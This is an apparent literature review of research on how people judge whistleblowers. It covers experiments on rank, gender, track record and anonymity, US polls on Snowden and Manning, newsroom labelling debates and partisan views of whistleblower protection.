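In *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (2016), Wellman, Mayer and colleagues tested how rank changes reactions to "moral objection", which means opposing a questionable practice or refusing to take part in it. In the first of three experiments, 239 working adults recalled a time when a coworker had behaved unethically and they had done nothing about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to describe another coworker, of high or low rank, who had either acted or kept quiet.

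The other two experiments used fictional people. In one, 186 online workers completed a hiring exercise that made a white man the obvious choice, then read the answers of someone who had either completed it too or refused because it was biased. In the other, 134 students analyzed a rug business with teammates whose messages came from a computer program. One teammate either finished the work or refused because children might have made the rugs. Participants in all three experiments rated the person's warmth on a 7-point scale.

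| Average warmth rating | Low rank, went along | Low rank, objected | High rank, went along | High rank, objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered coworker | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
| Biased hiring exercise | 5.06 | 3.16 | 4.75 | 3.62 |
| Rug business | 5.56 | 3.82 | 5.61 | 4.70 |

Objecting made low-ranking people seem colder in every experiment. The effect was weaker for high-ranking people, and high-ranking coworkers whom participants remembered seemed warmer when they had objected. The students in the rug experiment also wrote feedback to their teammate, which two coders rated from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative). The average rating rose from 1.47 to 3.48 when an ordinary member objected, but only from 2.06 to 2.60 when the team's leader did.

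Wellman and colleagues attribute this to role expectations. People expect managers to take moral stands and junior staff to follow instructions, so a junior objector seems to be overstepping their role. The first experiment supports this explanation. Participants found objecting more reasonable and appropriate when a senior coworker did it, and that judgment accounted for part of the difference in warmth.

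These results apply more to Marta's colleagues than to the public. Nearly all the participants had gone along with the practice themselves, and do-gooder derogation should be strongest among such people. They also rated warmth, and a person can seem cold but truthful. The invented senior objectors had no part in causing the problem, so the experiments left out the main reason to distrust a senior whistleblower, which is that they may share the blame. The best evidence on shared blame is still the 2019 study in which alumni and fraternity and sorority members preferred whistleblowers who had only witnessed the wrongdoing.

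### Expertise and a record of being right

There is very little experimental evidence on expertise. Wellman and colleagues included an expert objector in the hiring experiment and report in a footnote that expertise helped in the same way as rank, but less. Outside whistleblowing, The Loop's *What influences the credibility of messages on gender equality* reports that people generally see scientists as neutral and trustworthy and activists as less reliable. An AI lab insider might therefore be more persuasive as a researcher than as a campaigner, but this is a guess based on evidence about a different subject.

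A record of accurate reports has clearer benefits. *Reject or Protect*, a set of six studies on reports of workplace abuse, includes an experiment in which 499 people heard a recording of a woman accusing a teammate of offensive remarks. They then rated the priority the case should have from 1 to 5, knowing that a higher rating made punishment more likely. Some learned that her two earlier reports had proved accurate, and others that nobody had been able to check them. Separately, a witness either confirmed the new accusation or did not reply.

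The average priority was 3.17 when the whistleblower had neither a proven record nor a witness, 3.95 when she had either one, and 4.19 when she had both. A proven record raised the priority as much as a witness did. This matters for warnings about future events, which no witness can confirm, although few whistleblowers have made earlier warnings that people can check.

### Gender: who reports, whom people believe and who suffers retaliation

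Women do not seem less willing than men to report wrongdoing. *Reject or Protect* analyzes a 2016 survey of US federal employees in which 57 percent of women who had experienced or seen abuse at work reported it, compared with 50 percent of men. In *Women and Whistle-Blowing*, Handayani and Helmayunita found no difference between male and female Indonesian accounting students in an experiment on reporting procurement fraud.

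Whether people believe a woman as readily as a man depends on the evidence. In two more experiments from *Reject or Protect*, each with 493 participants, the accuser was randomly either "Michael" or "Sabrina". Software generated both voices so that the words, tone and speed were the same. In one experiment, a witness either confirmed the accusation or did not reply. In the other, the researchers either found the abusive message in a chat log or discovered that the log had expired.

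| Average priority (1 to 5) | Woman, no evidence | Man, no evidence | Woman, evidence | Man, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | 3.49 | 3.76 | 4.25 | 4.12 |
| Chat log | 3.23 | 3.48 | 4.37 | 4.25 |

When the reports came without evidence, participants gave the woman's a priority about a quarter of a point lower than the man's. With evidence, the gap disappeared, and the small differences in her favor could easily be chance. Evidence mattered much more than gender, since the chat log raised the woman's rating by 1.14 points and the man's by 0.77. Two further experiments with written stories showed the same pattern, and in the one that measured credibility, participants found the woman less believable when she had no evidence.

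The federal survey suggests that something similar happens at work. Among 2,469 employees who had reported abuse, about 23 percent of women and 27 percent of men said someone had taken action against the abuser, after adjusting for age, minority status, length of service and type of abuse. The reporter's minority status made no significant difference. This comparison is less reliable than the experiments because the men and women may have had different amounts of evidence.

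All of these studies concern abuse, where the person reporting is usually the victim. Someone who believes that women exaggerate insults might not believe the same about their reports of accounting fraud or faulty valves. In the employee-protest experiment by Heumann and colleagues, the employee's gender did not significantly affect support. In *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure in News Stories*, Waters (2022) randomly varied whether the source in a news story was a man or a woman, and a whistleblower or an official. Readers trusted women more in nearly all versions, though Waters calls the findings preliminary.

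The effect of a whistleblower's gender may also depend on the subject of the warning. In *He Said, She Said*, Khan, Rand and Shurchkov (2024) showed people a simulated social media feed and let them flag doubtful posts. On average, participants flagged posts by women less often than identical posts by men. But male participants became more likely to flag women's posts as the topic became more stereotypically male, while female participants did not. The experiment did not involve whistleblowers, but if the result applies to them, a woman who warns about gas valves or AI models could lose credibility with some men.

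The evidence that women suffer more retaliation is stronger, at least for those with power. Using archival data on 33,715 people and three experiments, Kundro and Rothbard (2023) found in *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?* that power protected women who raised moral objections less than it protected men. Wellman and colleagues did not vary the objector's gender, so the advantage they found for senior people may apply mainly to men.

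In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Rothbard describes one of the experiments. Participants brainstormed ideas using the internet, and then a fictitious teammate, "Kevin" or "Kate", refused to continue because this could lead to plagiarism. The researchers varied whether the teammate had high or average power, and whether the teammate simply called plagiarism a serious moral issue or explained that it could get the platform and its workers into trouble. They coded whether participants' replies were hostile. One participant called the teammate "a petulant little child".

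Explaining how the wrongdoing endangered the organization reduced hostility toward both men and women. Only powerful men could object on moral grounds alone without provoking more hostility. Rothbard says that observers saw powerful women who objected as lacking self-control, rather than as cold, and that women retaliated against them as much as men did. This suggests that Marta would face less hostility if she told colleagues that selling a cracked valve could ruin the company, as well as that it is wrong. The same argument may not work with the public, who have less reason to care what happens to the company.

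Survey evidence on whistleblowers more broadly suggests the same. CFO magazine describes a survey of 3,288 employees of a mostly civilian US military unit in which women perceived more retaliation than men, though perceived retaliation may differ from actual retaliation. Research on other characteristics is even scarcer. Kenny and Batishcheva (2025) argue that the field lacks even the concepts to describe how gender, race, class or ethnicity might affect a whistleblower's experience.

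### Anonymous reports and the professionals who judge them

An anonymous report gives observers little information about the whistleblower's expertise or motive. Most experiments on anonymity have used professional investigators and auditors, who have a duty to follow up allegations and can gather evidence themselves. The general public has neither this duty nor this ability, so the results may not apply to people who read about a case in a newspaper.

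In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008), 47 heads of internal audit departments and 47 of their deputies read a case of alleged accounting fraud. The report of the fraud was randomly either anonymous or from a named person. The auditors found the anonymous report less credible, but they did not devote significantly fewer resources to investigating it. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside.

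Guthrie also varied how the fraud had happened. In some versions, the wrongdoers had exploited serious weaknesses in financial controls that the auditors' own department had checked. In others, they had got around the controls. The auditors rated the report less credible when it implied that their department had missed the weaknesses. So even professionals may doubt a whistleblower whose claim reflects badly on them.

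Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) also report in *Chief audit executives' evaluations of whistle-blowing allegations* that auditors found anonymous allegations less credible. In their study, auditors devoted more resources to the allegations that implicated their own department, whereas Guthrie's earlier summary found no significant difference. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) likewise found that investigators who read a simulated exchange of messages thought anonymous whistleblowers less credible than identified ones.

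One well-known study of anonymity has been retracted and should no longer count as evidence. Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, gave a similar case to 83 members of audit committees, the company directors who oversee financial reporting. They concluded that such directors might not investigate anonymous allegations properly. According to the journal's retraction notice (2015), Hunton's university found compelling evidence that he had fabricated data in two other studies without his coauthors' knowledge. He had also produced the data for this study and did not provide evidence that they were valid. Guthrie's summary relies on the retracted study to compare auditors with these directors, so that comparison is no longer supported.

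Researchers disagree about whether anonymity would help women. *Reject or Protect* warns that organizations may ignore anonymous reports because they often lack corroboration. But Alyssa Tedder-King, one of its authors, told Maryland Today, a University of Maryland news site, that she recommended anonymous reporting because people cannot hold a reporter's gender against her if they do not know it. Anonymity would remove a disadvantage of about a quarter of a point in the experiments, but it might hurt a woman more than it helps her if she has no evidence and her name would have made the report more credible.

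Little is known about how the public judges anonymous whistleblowers. If Marta gives her records to a newspaper and asks it to withhold her name, the reporter can still confirm where she works and check the documents, but readers have to trust the newspaper instead of Marta. *Same Scandal, Different Standards* (2021), an experiment with 591 people, found that participants' opinions on which details journalists should reveal about a whistleblower scandal depended on their ideology, the publisher and the target of the accusation. It did not establish whether withholding a name makes the accusation less believable.

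### Who the well-known whistleblowers are

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* gives a rough picture of the people behind famous disclosures. The researchers drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that works with whistleblowers. They used interviews and press reports to fill in the details of each case. The ranges below allow for details they could not find.

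| Characteristic | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Member of the organization | At least 90% |
| Mid-level employee or executive | Roughly 80% of the members |
| Male | 70–73% |
| Postgraduate degree | 50–67% |
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Apparently had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Apparently had a grudge | At least 33% |

The randomly drawn cases are representative of the lists, but not of whistleblowers in general. Suppose that half of 1,000 whistleblowers stay anonymous, and that 6 percent of the named ones become famous but only 1 percent of the anonymous ones, because journalists prefer stories about people they can identify. The lists would then contain 30 named people and 5 anonymous ones, making only 14 percent anonymous. Guthrie cites company hotline figures for 2003 to 2006 in which 54 percent of all reports, and 36 percent of those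 about fraud and corruption, were anonymous.

The same problem affects rank and gender. Senior men may appear often because they report more, because they have more access to secrets, or because journalists and officials take them more seriously. The dataset cannot distinguish these explanations, since it leaves out people who kept quiet and people whose disclosures failed. It is also so small that four anonymous cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 4 to 31 percent, even among the people on the lists.

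The researchers compared several sources and looked at what each person stood to gain, to avoid simply accepting whistleblowers' own accounts of their motives. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Still, people with admirable motives may be more likely to be on a list of notable whistleblowers, so 87 percent is probably a poor estimate for whistleblowers in general.

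At least 26 of the 30 people in these cases apparently had a moral motive and at least 10 had a grudge, so at least 6 must have had both. An observer who learns that Marta resents her manager has therefore learned very little about whether she also wants to protect customers.

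## Polls on Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, and the effect of the words used

Participants in most of the experiments described so far judged an invented person. Pollsters have asked Americans about two real people, Edward Snowden many times since 2013 and Chelsea Manning less often. The answers vary widely. In the last days of July 2013, 55 percent of voters in one poll called Snowden a whistle-blower, and 11 percent in another called him a hero.

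The classified documents that Snowden gave journalists in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting telephone and internet data on hundreds of millions of Americans. According to The New York Review of Books' *Whistleblower, Leaker, Traitor, Spy* (2013), he went immediately to the media. Earlier NSA whistleblowers, including Thomas Drake, had tried official channels, and federal agents investigated them instead of the agency. American prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage, but Russia granted him temporary asylum on August 1, 2013, and citizenship in 2022.

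Manning, a soldier in the US Army, gave WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, about 250,000 diplomatic cables, 500,000 army reports, and a video of American airstrikes that killed civilians in Baghdad. On July 30, 2013, a military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her on other counts. She was sentenced to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017. Manning announced that she was a woman just after her sentencing, so the polls from 2013 call her Bradley.

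### Whistle-blower, hero, patriot or traitor

In the best-known poll, Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Voters Say Snowden Is Whistle-Blower, Not Traitor* (2013), interviewers described Snowden as a national security consultant who had released information about "the phone scanning program" and asked voters whether he was a whistle-blower or a traitor. When Quinnipiac University (2013) repeated the question three weeks later, the percentages were identical.

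Other pollsters offered different labels. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether Snowden was a patriot or a traitor, as did a poll described in Reason's *Poll Finds Public Split on Whether Edward Snowden Is a Hero* (2013). Rasmussen Reports' *12% See NSA Leaker Snowden As Hero, 21% As Traitor* describes a poll that used "hero" instead of "patriot" and gave respondents two ways to avoid choosing. The company asked a similar question in 2018 and reported the results in *Five Years Later, Many Say Snowden is Neither Hero Nor Traitor*.

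| Date | Pollster | Sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 28–July 8, 2013 | Quinnipiac University | 2,014 registered voters | "more of a traitor, or more of a whistle-blower" | Whistle-blower 55%, traitor 34% |
| July 28–31, 2013 | Quinnipiac University | 1,468 registered voters | The same | Whistle-blower 55%, traitor 34% |
| June 2013 | Reuters/Ipsos | Online poll of Americans | "Patriot" or "traitor" | Patriot 31%, traitor 23%, no label 46% |
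| June 17–18, 2013 | Rasmussen Reports | 1,000 adults | "a hero, a traitor, somewhere in between, or is it too early to tell?" | Hero 12%, traitor 21%, in between 34%, too early 29% |
| July 28–29, 2013 | Rasmussen Reports | 1,000 likely voters | Included "hero" and "traitor" | Hero 11%, traitor 32% |
| September 4–8, 2013 | Reason | 1,013 adults | "Patriot" or "traitor for leaking government secrets" | Patriot 35%, traitor 39%, mixed 16% |
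| August 8–9, 2018 | Rasmussen Reports | 1,000 likely voters | "a hero, a traitor or somewhere in between" | Hero 14%, traitor 29%, in between 48% |

The two polls from late July 2013 are the most useful pair to compare because their dates overlap, so events cannot explain the difference in their results. About a third of voters chose "traitor" in both, with 34 percent in Quinnipiac's poll and 32 percent in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2013). But 55 percent chose "whistle-blower" in Quinnipiac's poll, while 11 percent chose "hero" in Rasmussen's. Presumably, many people who would call Snowden a whistle-blower would not have called him a hero, and 57 percent of Rasmussen's voters chose neither "hero" nor "traitor."

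Quinnipiac asked voters to choose between "traitor" and "whistle-blower". The Week's *What America thinks of Edward Snowden* quotes Katy Steinmetz of *Time*, who complained that the pollster should have offered a third option, such as "leaker". Someone who thought that Snowden had revealed something important but handled it recklessly would probably have chosen "whistle-blower" because "traitor" was worse. The 55 percent who chose "whistle-blower" therefore include lukewarm supporters as well as admirers.

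The 55 percent of voters who called Snowden a whistle-blower in the July poll also included supporters of the phone-scanning program. In the same poll, 51 percent supported the program, and since the two figures add up to 106 percent, at least 6 percent of voters must have done both. They may have used the word "whistle-blower" loosely, for anyone who reveals a secret that the public ought to know, or they may have approved of the program but not of its secrecy.

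It also matters how pollsters record people who choose neither label. According to GMA News' *Reuters/IPSOS Poll*, 46 percent of people in the June poll said they did not know whether Snowden was a patriot or a traitor. HuffPost's *POLLSTER UPDATE* (2013) describes the same 46 percent as people who could apply neither label. This result combines people who have never heard of Snowden with people who have followed the story closely but reject both words.

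### Whether the leak was right

Respondents divided more evenly on questions without labels. Most of the polls in the next table date from the two weeks after Snowden identified himself. They include Gallup's *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013) and Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013). Pew Research Center (2014) and YouGov (2016) measured opinion later.

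| Date | Pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 10–11, 2013 | Gallup | 1,008 adults | Was it right or wrong to share the information with the press? | Right 44%, wrong 42% |
| June 11–13, 2013 | CNN/ORC | Adults | Do you approve or disapprove of Snowden's actions? | Approve 44%, disapprove 52% |
| June 2013 | HuffPost/YouGov | Online poll of adults | Was releasing top-secret information to the media right or wrong? | Right 38%, wrong 35%, not sure 28% |
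| June 2013 | *Time* | Adults | Did he do "a good thing in informing the American public or a bad thing"? | Good 54%, bad 30% |
| June 12–16, 2013 | Pew Research Center | 1,512 adults | Does the release serve or harm the public interest? | Serves 49%, harms 44% |
| January 2014 | Pew Research Center | Adults | Did the leaks serve or harm the public interest? | Served 45%, harmed 43% |
| September 14, 2016 | YouGov | 2,937 adults | Was leaking top-secret information to the media right or wrong? | Right, wrong and unsure each between 31% and 37% |

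The *Time* poll stands out, and HuffPost's polling editors suggest two reasons. Interviewers asked about Snowden as someone who had informed the American public, which is a flattering description of a leak. Before that question, they also read out several statements about the surveillance, including one suggesting that the program might be even larger than people knew. These statements could easily have made Snowden's disclosure seem more valuable.

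The Gallup and CNN results on Snowden differ less than they appear to. In both polls, 44 percent took his side, but about 14 percent of Gallup's participants gave no opinion, compared with about 4 percent of CNN's. If CNN's interviewers or wording pushed undecided people toward an answer, most of them seem to have chosen disapproval. This may be enough to explain why Gallup found an even split and CNN found a majority against him.

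People who had heard more about Snowden's story viewed him more favorably. In the HuffPost/YouGov poll, 50 percent of those who had heard a lot said he did the right thing and 34 percent said he did the wrong thing. People who already worried about surveillance may have followed the news more closely, so this does not prove that the facts persuaded them.

Polls also used different verbs for what Snowden did. *Time* used "informing", Quinnipiac used "released", and Rasmussen used "leaking". In a question about Manning listed in *Questions* (2013), Rasmussen Reports said she had "been accused of stealing" classified information. All four verbs can describe handing over secret documents, but "stealing" suggests to respondents how they should answer.

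### How people can approve of a leak and want a prosecution

Pew found that 49 percent of Americans thought the leak served the public interest, yet 54 percent wanted the government to pursue a criminal case against the person responsible. Beaujon (2013) reports a similar result from the *Time* poll, in which 54 percent called the disclosure a good thing and 53 percent said Snowden should face prosecution. Because each pair of figures adds up to more than 100 percent, at least 3 percent of respondents in the Pew poll and 7 percent in the *Time* poll must have given both answers.

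These are minimums, and the real overlap was probably larger. If the answers to Pew's two questions had been unrelated, about 26 percent of Americans (0.49 × 0.54) would have given both. But the groups that saw more public benefit in the leak also tended to be less keen on prosecution, so the true share may have been below 26 percent. The totals alone are not enough to calculate it.

These views are compatible for the same reason that Owen could admire Marta and still want a court to fine her. Someone may be glad to know about the surveillance but believe that people who break a promise to keep secrets should face consequences. If the government never prosecuted a popular leaker, many people with access to secrets might feel free to decide for themselves what the public should know. A supporter of Snowden could also want a trial because a court can weigh his reasons against the damage better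 than a newspaper can, although that depends on whether the court would let him argue that he acted in the public interest.

People may also have approved of only some of Snowden's disclosures. Beaujon notes that Snowden told a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA had been hacking computers there and in mainland China. An American who welcomed the news about domestic phone records might have seen no reason to reveal the hacking.

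Americans were more lenient toward the journalists than toward Snowden. In Gallup's poll, 59 percent said the newspapers were right to publish the information, but only 44 percent said Snowden was right to give it to them. At least 15 percent of Americans supported publication without saying Snowden was right to leak. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2013) shows that only 15 percent wanted to prosecute reporters who publish leaked information. Reporters had made no promise to the NSA, so people could value the disclosure without excusing a breach of trust.

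People who want a leaker prosecuted do not necessarily want a long sentence. Rasmussen Reports' *51% Believe Manning Should Have to Serve Entire Sentence* (2013) found that, after Manning received 35 years, 32 percent of likely voters thought the punishment was too light and 19 percent thought it was too severe. About half thought it was about right or had no opinion.

Wording affects these results as well. In *Questions* (2018), Rasmussen Reports asked voters whether Snowden should be "tried for treason" or pardoned. Voters preferred the trial, although only 29 percent had called him a traitor. They could not choose an ordinary prosecution for leaking documents, and the real charge was espionage, not treason.

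Even simpler questions produced conflicting results. YouGov reported that somewhat more people opposed prosecuting Snowden than supported it in a June 2013 Economist/YouGov poll. Pew's telephone poll that month found a 16-point margin in favor of prosecution. Pew asked about "the person responsible for leaking the classified information" without naming Snowden, which may have made the question seem to be about leaking in general. But the polls also used different methods, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

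### Manning and the kind of information disclosed

Manning fared worse than Snowden in polls. In June 2013, during her trial, 52 percent of likely voters called her a traitor, according to Rasmussen Reports' *52% View WikiLeaks Suspect Bradley Manning As A Traitor* (2013). Two weeks later, the same company found that 21 percent of adults called Snowden a traitor.

The polls differed too much to show that people were more than twice as hostile to Manning as to Snowden. The company asked whether Manning was "a heroic whistleblower and political prisoner" or "a traitor who endangered lives and national security", and offered no middle choice. Someone who thought that she had exposed wrongdoing but deserved prison had no good answer. The Snowden question had two middle choices, and 63 percent of people took one of them. The second poll also included adults who were unlikely to vote, and Snowden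 had been famous for barely a week.

Pew's polls are easier to compare because the two questions were nearly the same. In December 2010, 29 percent of Americans said WikiLeaks' release of the diplomatic cables served the public interest, and 53 percent said the release harmed the public interest. The figures for the NSA leak in 2013 were 49 and 44 percent. The surveillance affected ordinary Americans, whereas the cables mostly concerned foreign relations. Snowden's documents also reached the public through newspapers that selected what to print.

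A YouGov poll in Britain helps to isolate the effect of a leak's content because it asked about several leaks, all from Manning and all published by WikiLeaks. It found that 47 percent of British adults thought WikiLeaks was right to publish the video of the Baghdad airstrikes, but only 29 percent said so of the embassy reports and 26 percent of the military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. The video showed a specific event with identifiable victims, whereas few people would have read the hundreds of thousands of reports.

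### Age, party and the latest polls on pardons

*Whistleblowing or leaking?*, by Touchton, Klofstad and colleagues (2020), examines American opinion of Snowden, Manning and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Polls often group the three together, but Assange, unlike the other two, published documents that other people had taken. He did not belong to the organizations the documents came from, so he would not count as a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition.

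Age divided opinion of Snowden more clearly than party did in 2013. Pew found that 60 percent of people under 30 thought the leak served the public interest, compared with 36 percent of people aged 65 or older. Young adults were also the only age group in which more people opposed a criminal case against him than favored one. In Quinnipiac's July poll, 68 percent of voters under 30 called Snowden a whistle-blower and 23 percent called him a traitor, compared with 48 and 39 percent of the oldest voters.

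The parties barely differed. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent of Republicans and 39 percent of Democrats chose "traitor", while 55 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose "whistle-blower". By August, Democrats were more favorable than Republicans, by 56 to 51 percent. Chance could explain both small gaps. Pew found that 59 percent of each party wanted a criminal case. Gallup did find a difference in June. Democrats said by 49 to 39 percent that Snowden was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013), while more Republicans thought he was right than wrong.

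Opinion differed more within each party than between the two. Among Republicans and people who leaned Republican, 56 percent of supporters of the Tea Party, a movement against big government, told Pew that the leak served the public interest, compared with 42 percent of the rest. On the Democratic side, 57 percent of liberals said so, compared with 45 percent of moderates and conservatives. Distrust of government may explain the Tea Party result, but 52 percent of liberals approved of the surveillance, and their support for the leak seems to have had more to do with a belief that the public should know.

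More recently, YouGov asked adult citizens whether they would support a presidential pardon for Snowden, polling 1,113 in *Presidential Pardons* (2024) and 1,127 in *Presidential Pardons* (2026).

| Pardon for Snowden | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, December 2024 | 32% | 31% | 37% |
| Democrats, December 2024 | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Republicans, December 2024 | 32% | 33% | 36% |
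| Everyone, May 2026 | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Democrats, May 2026 | 19% | 43% | 38% |
| Republicans, May 2026 | 40% | 26% | 34% |

Democrats and Republicans supported pardoning Snowden equally in 2024, but 17 months later Republicans were 21 points more supportive. The gap more likely reflects Democrats' growing opposition to pardons in general than a change in their view of Snowden. The share of Democrats who thought presidents grant too many pardons rose from 26 to 63 percent over the same period, during which Donald Trump returned to office and issued pardons that most Democrats opposed. Democrats' support for pardoning Assange also fell, from 29 to 15 percent.

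Opinion on Manning's commutation split the opposite way. In May 2026, Democrats approved of it by 44 to 18 percent and Republicans disapproved by 43 to 24 percent. YouGov told respondents in the question that Obama had granted the commutation, so some may have been judging him as much as Manning. Overall, 28 percent approved, 30 percent disapproved and 41 percent were not sure.

Party differences over Snowden have also reversed before. YouGov's *A plurality (36%) of Americans support the prosecution of Julian Assange* (2019) reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats wanted to prosecute Snowden. In both this poll and Gallup's 2013 poll, supporters of the sitting president's party took the harder line. This may be because people sympathize less with leakers when their own party is in power.

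The age pattern may have followed one generation as it aged. In 2026, people aged 30 to 44 were the most favorable, supporting a pardon by 40 to 24 percent. They were about 17 to 31 when the story broke in 2013. Half of those under 30 in 2026 were not sure, and many had been small children when the story broke. Each age group includes only a few hundred people, but the 2024 poll also found the most support among people aged 30 to 44.

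### What newsrooms call them

Journalists had to decide what to call Edward Snowden before pollsters did. HuffPost reported at the time that *The Guardian*, which published Snowden's documents, called him a whistleblower, while other news organizations preferred "source" or "leaker".

The Associated Press, whose stories and style rules many other newsrooms use, advised its staff against calling Snowden and Manning "whistle-blowers". Kent, its standards editor, explained in *Whistle-blower or leaker?* that a whistle-blower exposes wrongdoing, and that a person who merely asserts that something is illegal or immoral does not qualify. Because people disputed whether Snowden and Manning had exposed wrongdoing, he advised reporters to call them "leakers" or, preferably, to describe what they had done. Reporters could still quote others who used "whistle-blower".

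Kent accepted that the right word might become clear only later, as people learned what wrongdoing had occurred or public opinion developed. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the NSA's mass collection of phone records. Under the Associated Press's definition, the ruling gave reporters a much stronger reason to call Snowden a whistle-blower, at least for revealing that program.

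Louis Clark, the president of the Government Accountability Project, told *The New York Review of Books* that the Associated Press was wrong. He said that someone who goes public needs only a reasonable belief that they are exposing abuse, and that "leaker" was a loaded term that helped the Obama administration, which was prosecuting people as leakers. The magazine replied that "whistleblower" is just as loaded in the other direction, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Many people now consider him an honorable whistleblower, but opinion was deeply divided at the time, so a strict newsroom would have had to call him a leaker.

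Reporters who wait for proof avoid endorsing a false accusation, but they withhold the more favorable word during the weeks when most people form an opinion. This rule would be especially hard on an AI lab insider who warns of future harm, because there may be no wrongdoing to confirm. Kent's other suggestion, to describe what the person did, avoids the problem.

Some whistleblowers dislike the term. Leyla Wydler, a stockbroker, warned regulators and newspapers in 2003 about what turned out to be a $7 billion fraud at her former employer, Stanford Financial Group. She told *The New York Review of Books* that she disliked being called a whistleblower because it reminded her of coworkers who had made her feel disloyal.

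### What would count as a true label effect

The gap between 55 percent for "whistle-blower" and 11 percent for "hero" cannot be attributed to the word alone, because Quinnipiac and Rasmussen also described Snowden differently, drew their samples differently and asked different questions beforehand. When polls come from different months, events add another difference. Snowden had not yet received asylum in Russia when Quinnipiac finished its second poll, but he had by the September poll in which "traitor" narrowly led. Events also came between these polls and Rasmussen Reports' 2014 *42% Think Snowden Is A Spy*, which introduced another label a year after the first leaks.

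None of these results comes from assigning the labels at random. Pew did randomize the order in which interviewers read out "serves the public interest" and "harms the public interest", so neither answer gained an advantage from being read first. But everyone heard the same words, so the poll cannot show how different words would have affected the answers. The employee-protest experiment by Heumann and colleagues instead tested which employees people were willing to call whistleblowers.

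A proper test would give everyone the same account of Marta's disclosure and vary one word. One group would read about "a whistleblower", another about "a leaker" and a third about "a snitch". All would answer the same questions about her honesty, the disclosure and whether she deserved punishment. The test would need about 400 people per version for a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support, and about 1,600 per version for a 5-point difference. A fourth group could read about "an employee", to show whether "whistleblower" raises support for her or "leaker" lowers it.

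Testing the labels that pollsters offer as answers would require a separate experiment. A word in the description might change what people think of Marta, whereas leaving out a middle option changes only how they can report what they already think. The polls on Snowden provide fairly good evidence that a missing middle option affects how people answer, but very little that descriptive wording changes their opinions.

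Labels in the description would probably matter most for people who know little about the case. HuffPost's editors made this point about Snowden in June 2013, when the story was a week old. Someone who had followed the story for years would be unlikely to change their mind over one word, but most people hearing about Marta for the first time would know only what a reporter had called her and a sentence or two about the heaters.

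## General support for whistleblowers and partisan splits over particular ones

Large majorities of both American parties say the law should protect whistleblowers. Yet in November 2019, 83 percent of Democrats wanted to protect the identity of the person who had reported President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and 78 percent of Republicans wanted to reveal it.

### Support in principle

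In September 2020 Marist, a college polling institute in New York State, polled 1,152 adults, including 723 likely voters, on three questions about whistleblowers. The table shows the likely voters' answers, as reported in the National Whistleblower Center's *Marist Poll* (2020) and in *No longer the 'skunks at the picnic'*, an opinion article in The Hill by the center's chairman, Stephen Kohn.

| | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
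|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees who report fraud in government programs should have stronger legal protection | 86% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| Congress should make stronger laws for people who report corporate fraud a priority | 81% | 88% | 82% | 74% |
| More likely to vote for a candidate who supports such laws | 44% | 56% | 45% | 27% |

Kohn also puts the figure for corporate fraud at 82 percent. Republicans were 14 to 16 points less supportive than Democrats on the first two questions, but about three quarters or more of them still sided with the whistleblowers.

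Support was weaker when pollsters asked for more commitment. Only 27 percent of likely voters wanted Congress to act immediately on corporate fraud, and 62 percent of Republicans said a candidate's position on the issue would make no difference to their vote.

Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy publication, commissioned the poll. Its sponsorship may have influenced the questions, though it is no reason to doubt Marist's counting. All three questions described people who report fraud, and none mentioned a false accusation or a damaging leak. The question on federal employees also used an agree-or-disagree format, which tends to inflate agreement. Support for protection would probably have been lower than 86 percent if the question had included an argument against it.

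One poll cannot show whether the fight over Trump's impeachment changed support for protecting whistleblowers, although the National Whistleblower Center concluded that the fight seemed to have had no effect. Kohn describes the poll as the first of its kind, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. Republican support may have been well above 78 percent before the Ukraine complaint.

A 2021 survey of 600 likely voters in Michigan and Ohio also found strong Republican support. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws, commissioned the survey. According to POGO's *Republican Voters Also Want More Protections for Whistleblowers*, 82 percent of Republicans in Michigan and 85 percent in Ohio said better protection would be an effective way to prevent corruption.

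In September 2022, however, only two House Republicans voted for a bill to strengthen protection for federal employees. POGO sees a disconnect between the party's politicians and their voters. The Marist poll suggests that opposing the bill carried little electoral risk, since most Republican voters said the issue would not affect their choice of candidate.

### The Ukraine complaint

On July 25, 2019, Trump asked Ukraine's president for investigations that could have damaged Joe Biden, a leading candidate to run against him in 2020. In August, a member of the US intelligence community filed a complaint about the call with its inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government. In late September, the White House released a record of the call, the government published the complaint, and House Democrats opened an impeachment inquiry.

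The whistleblower had used an official channel instead of going to the press. PBS's *Americans split on support for Trump impeachment inquiry* reports that Joseph Maguire, then Trump's acting director of national intelligence, told Congress that the whistleblower "did the right thing". If people judged whistleblowers only by how they disclose information, everyone should have supported this one.

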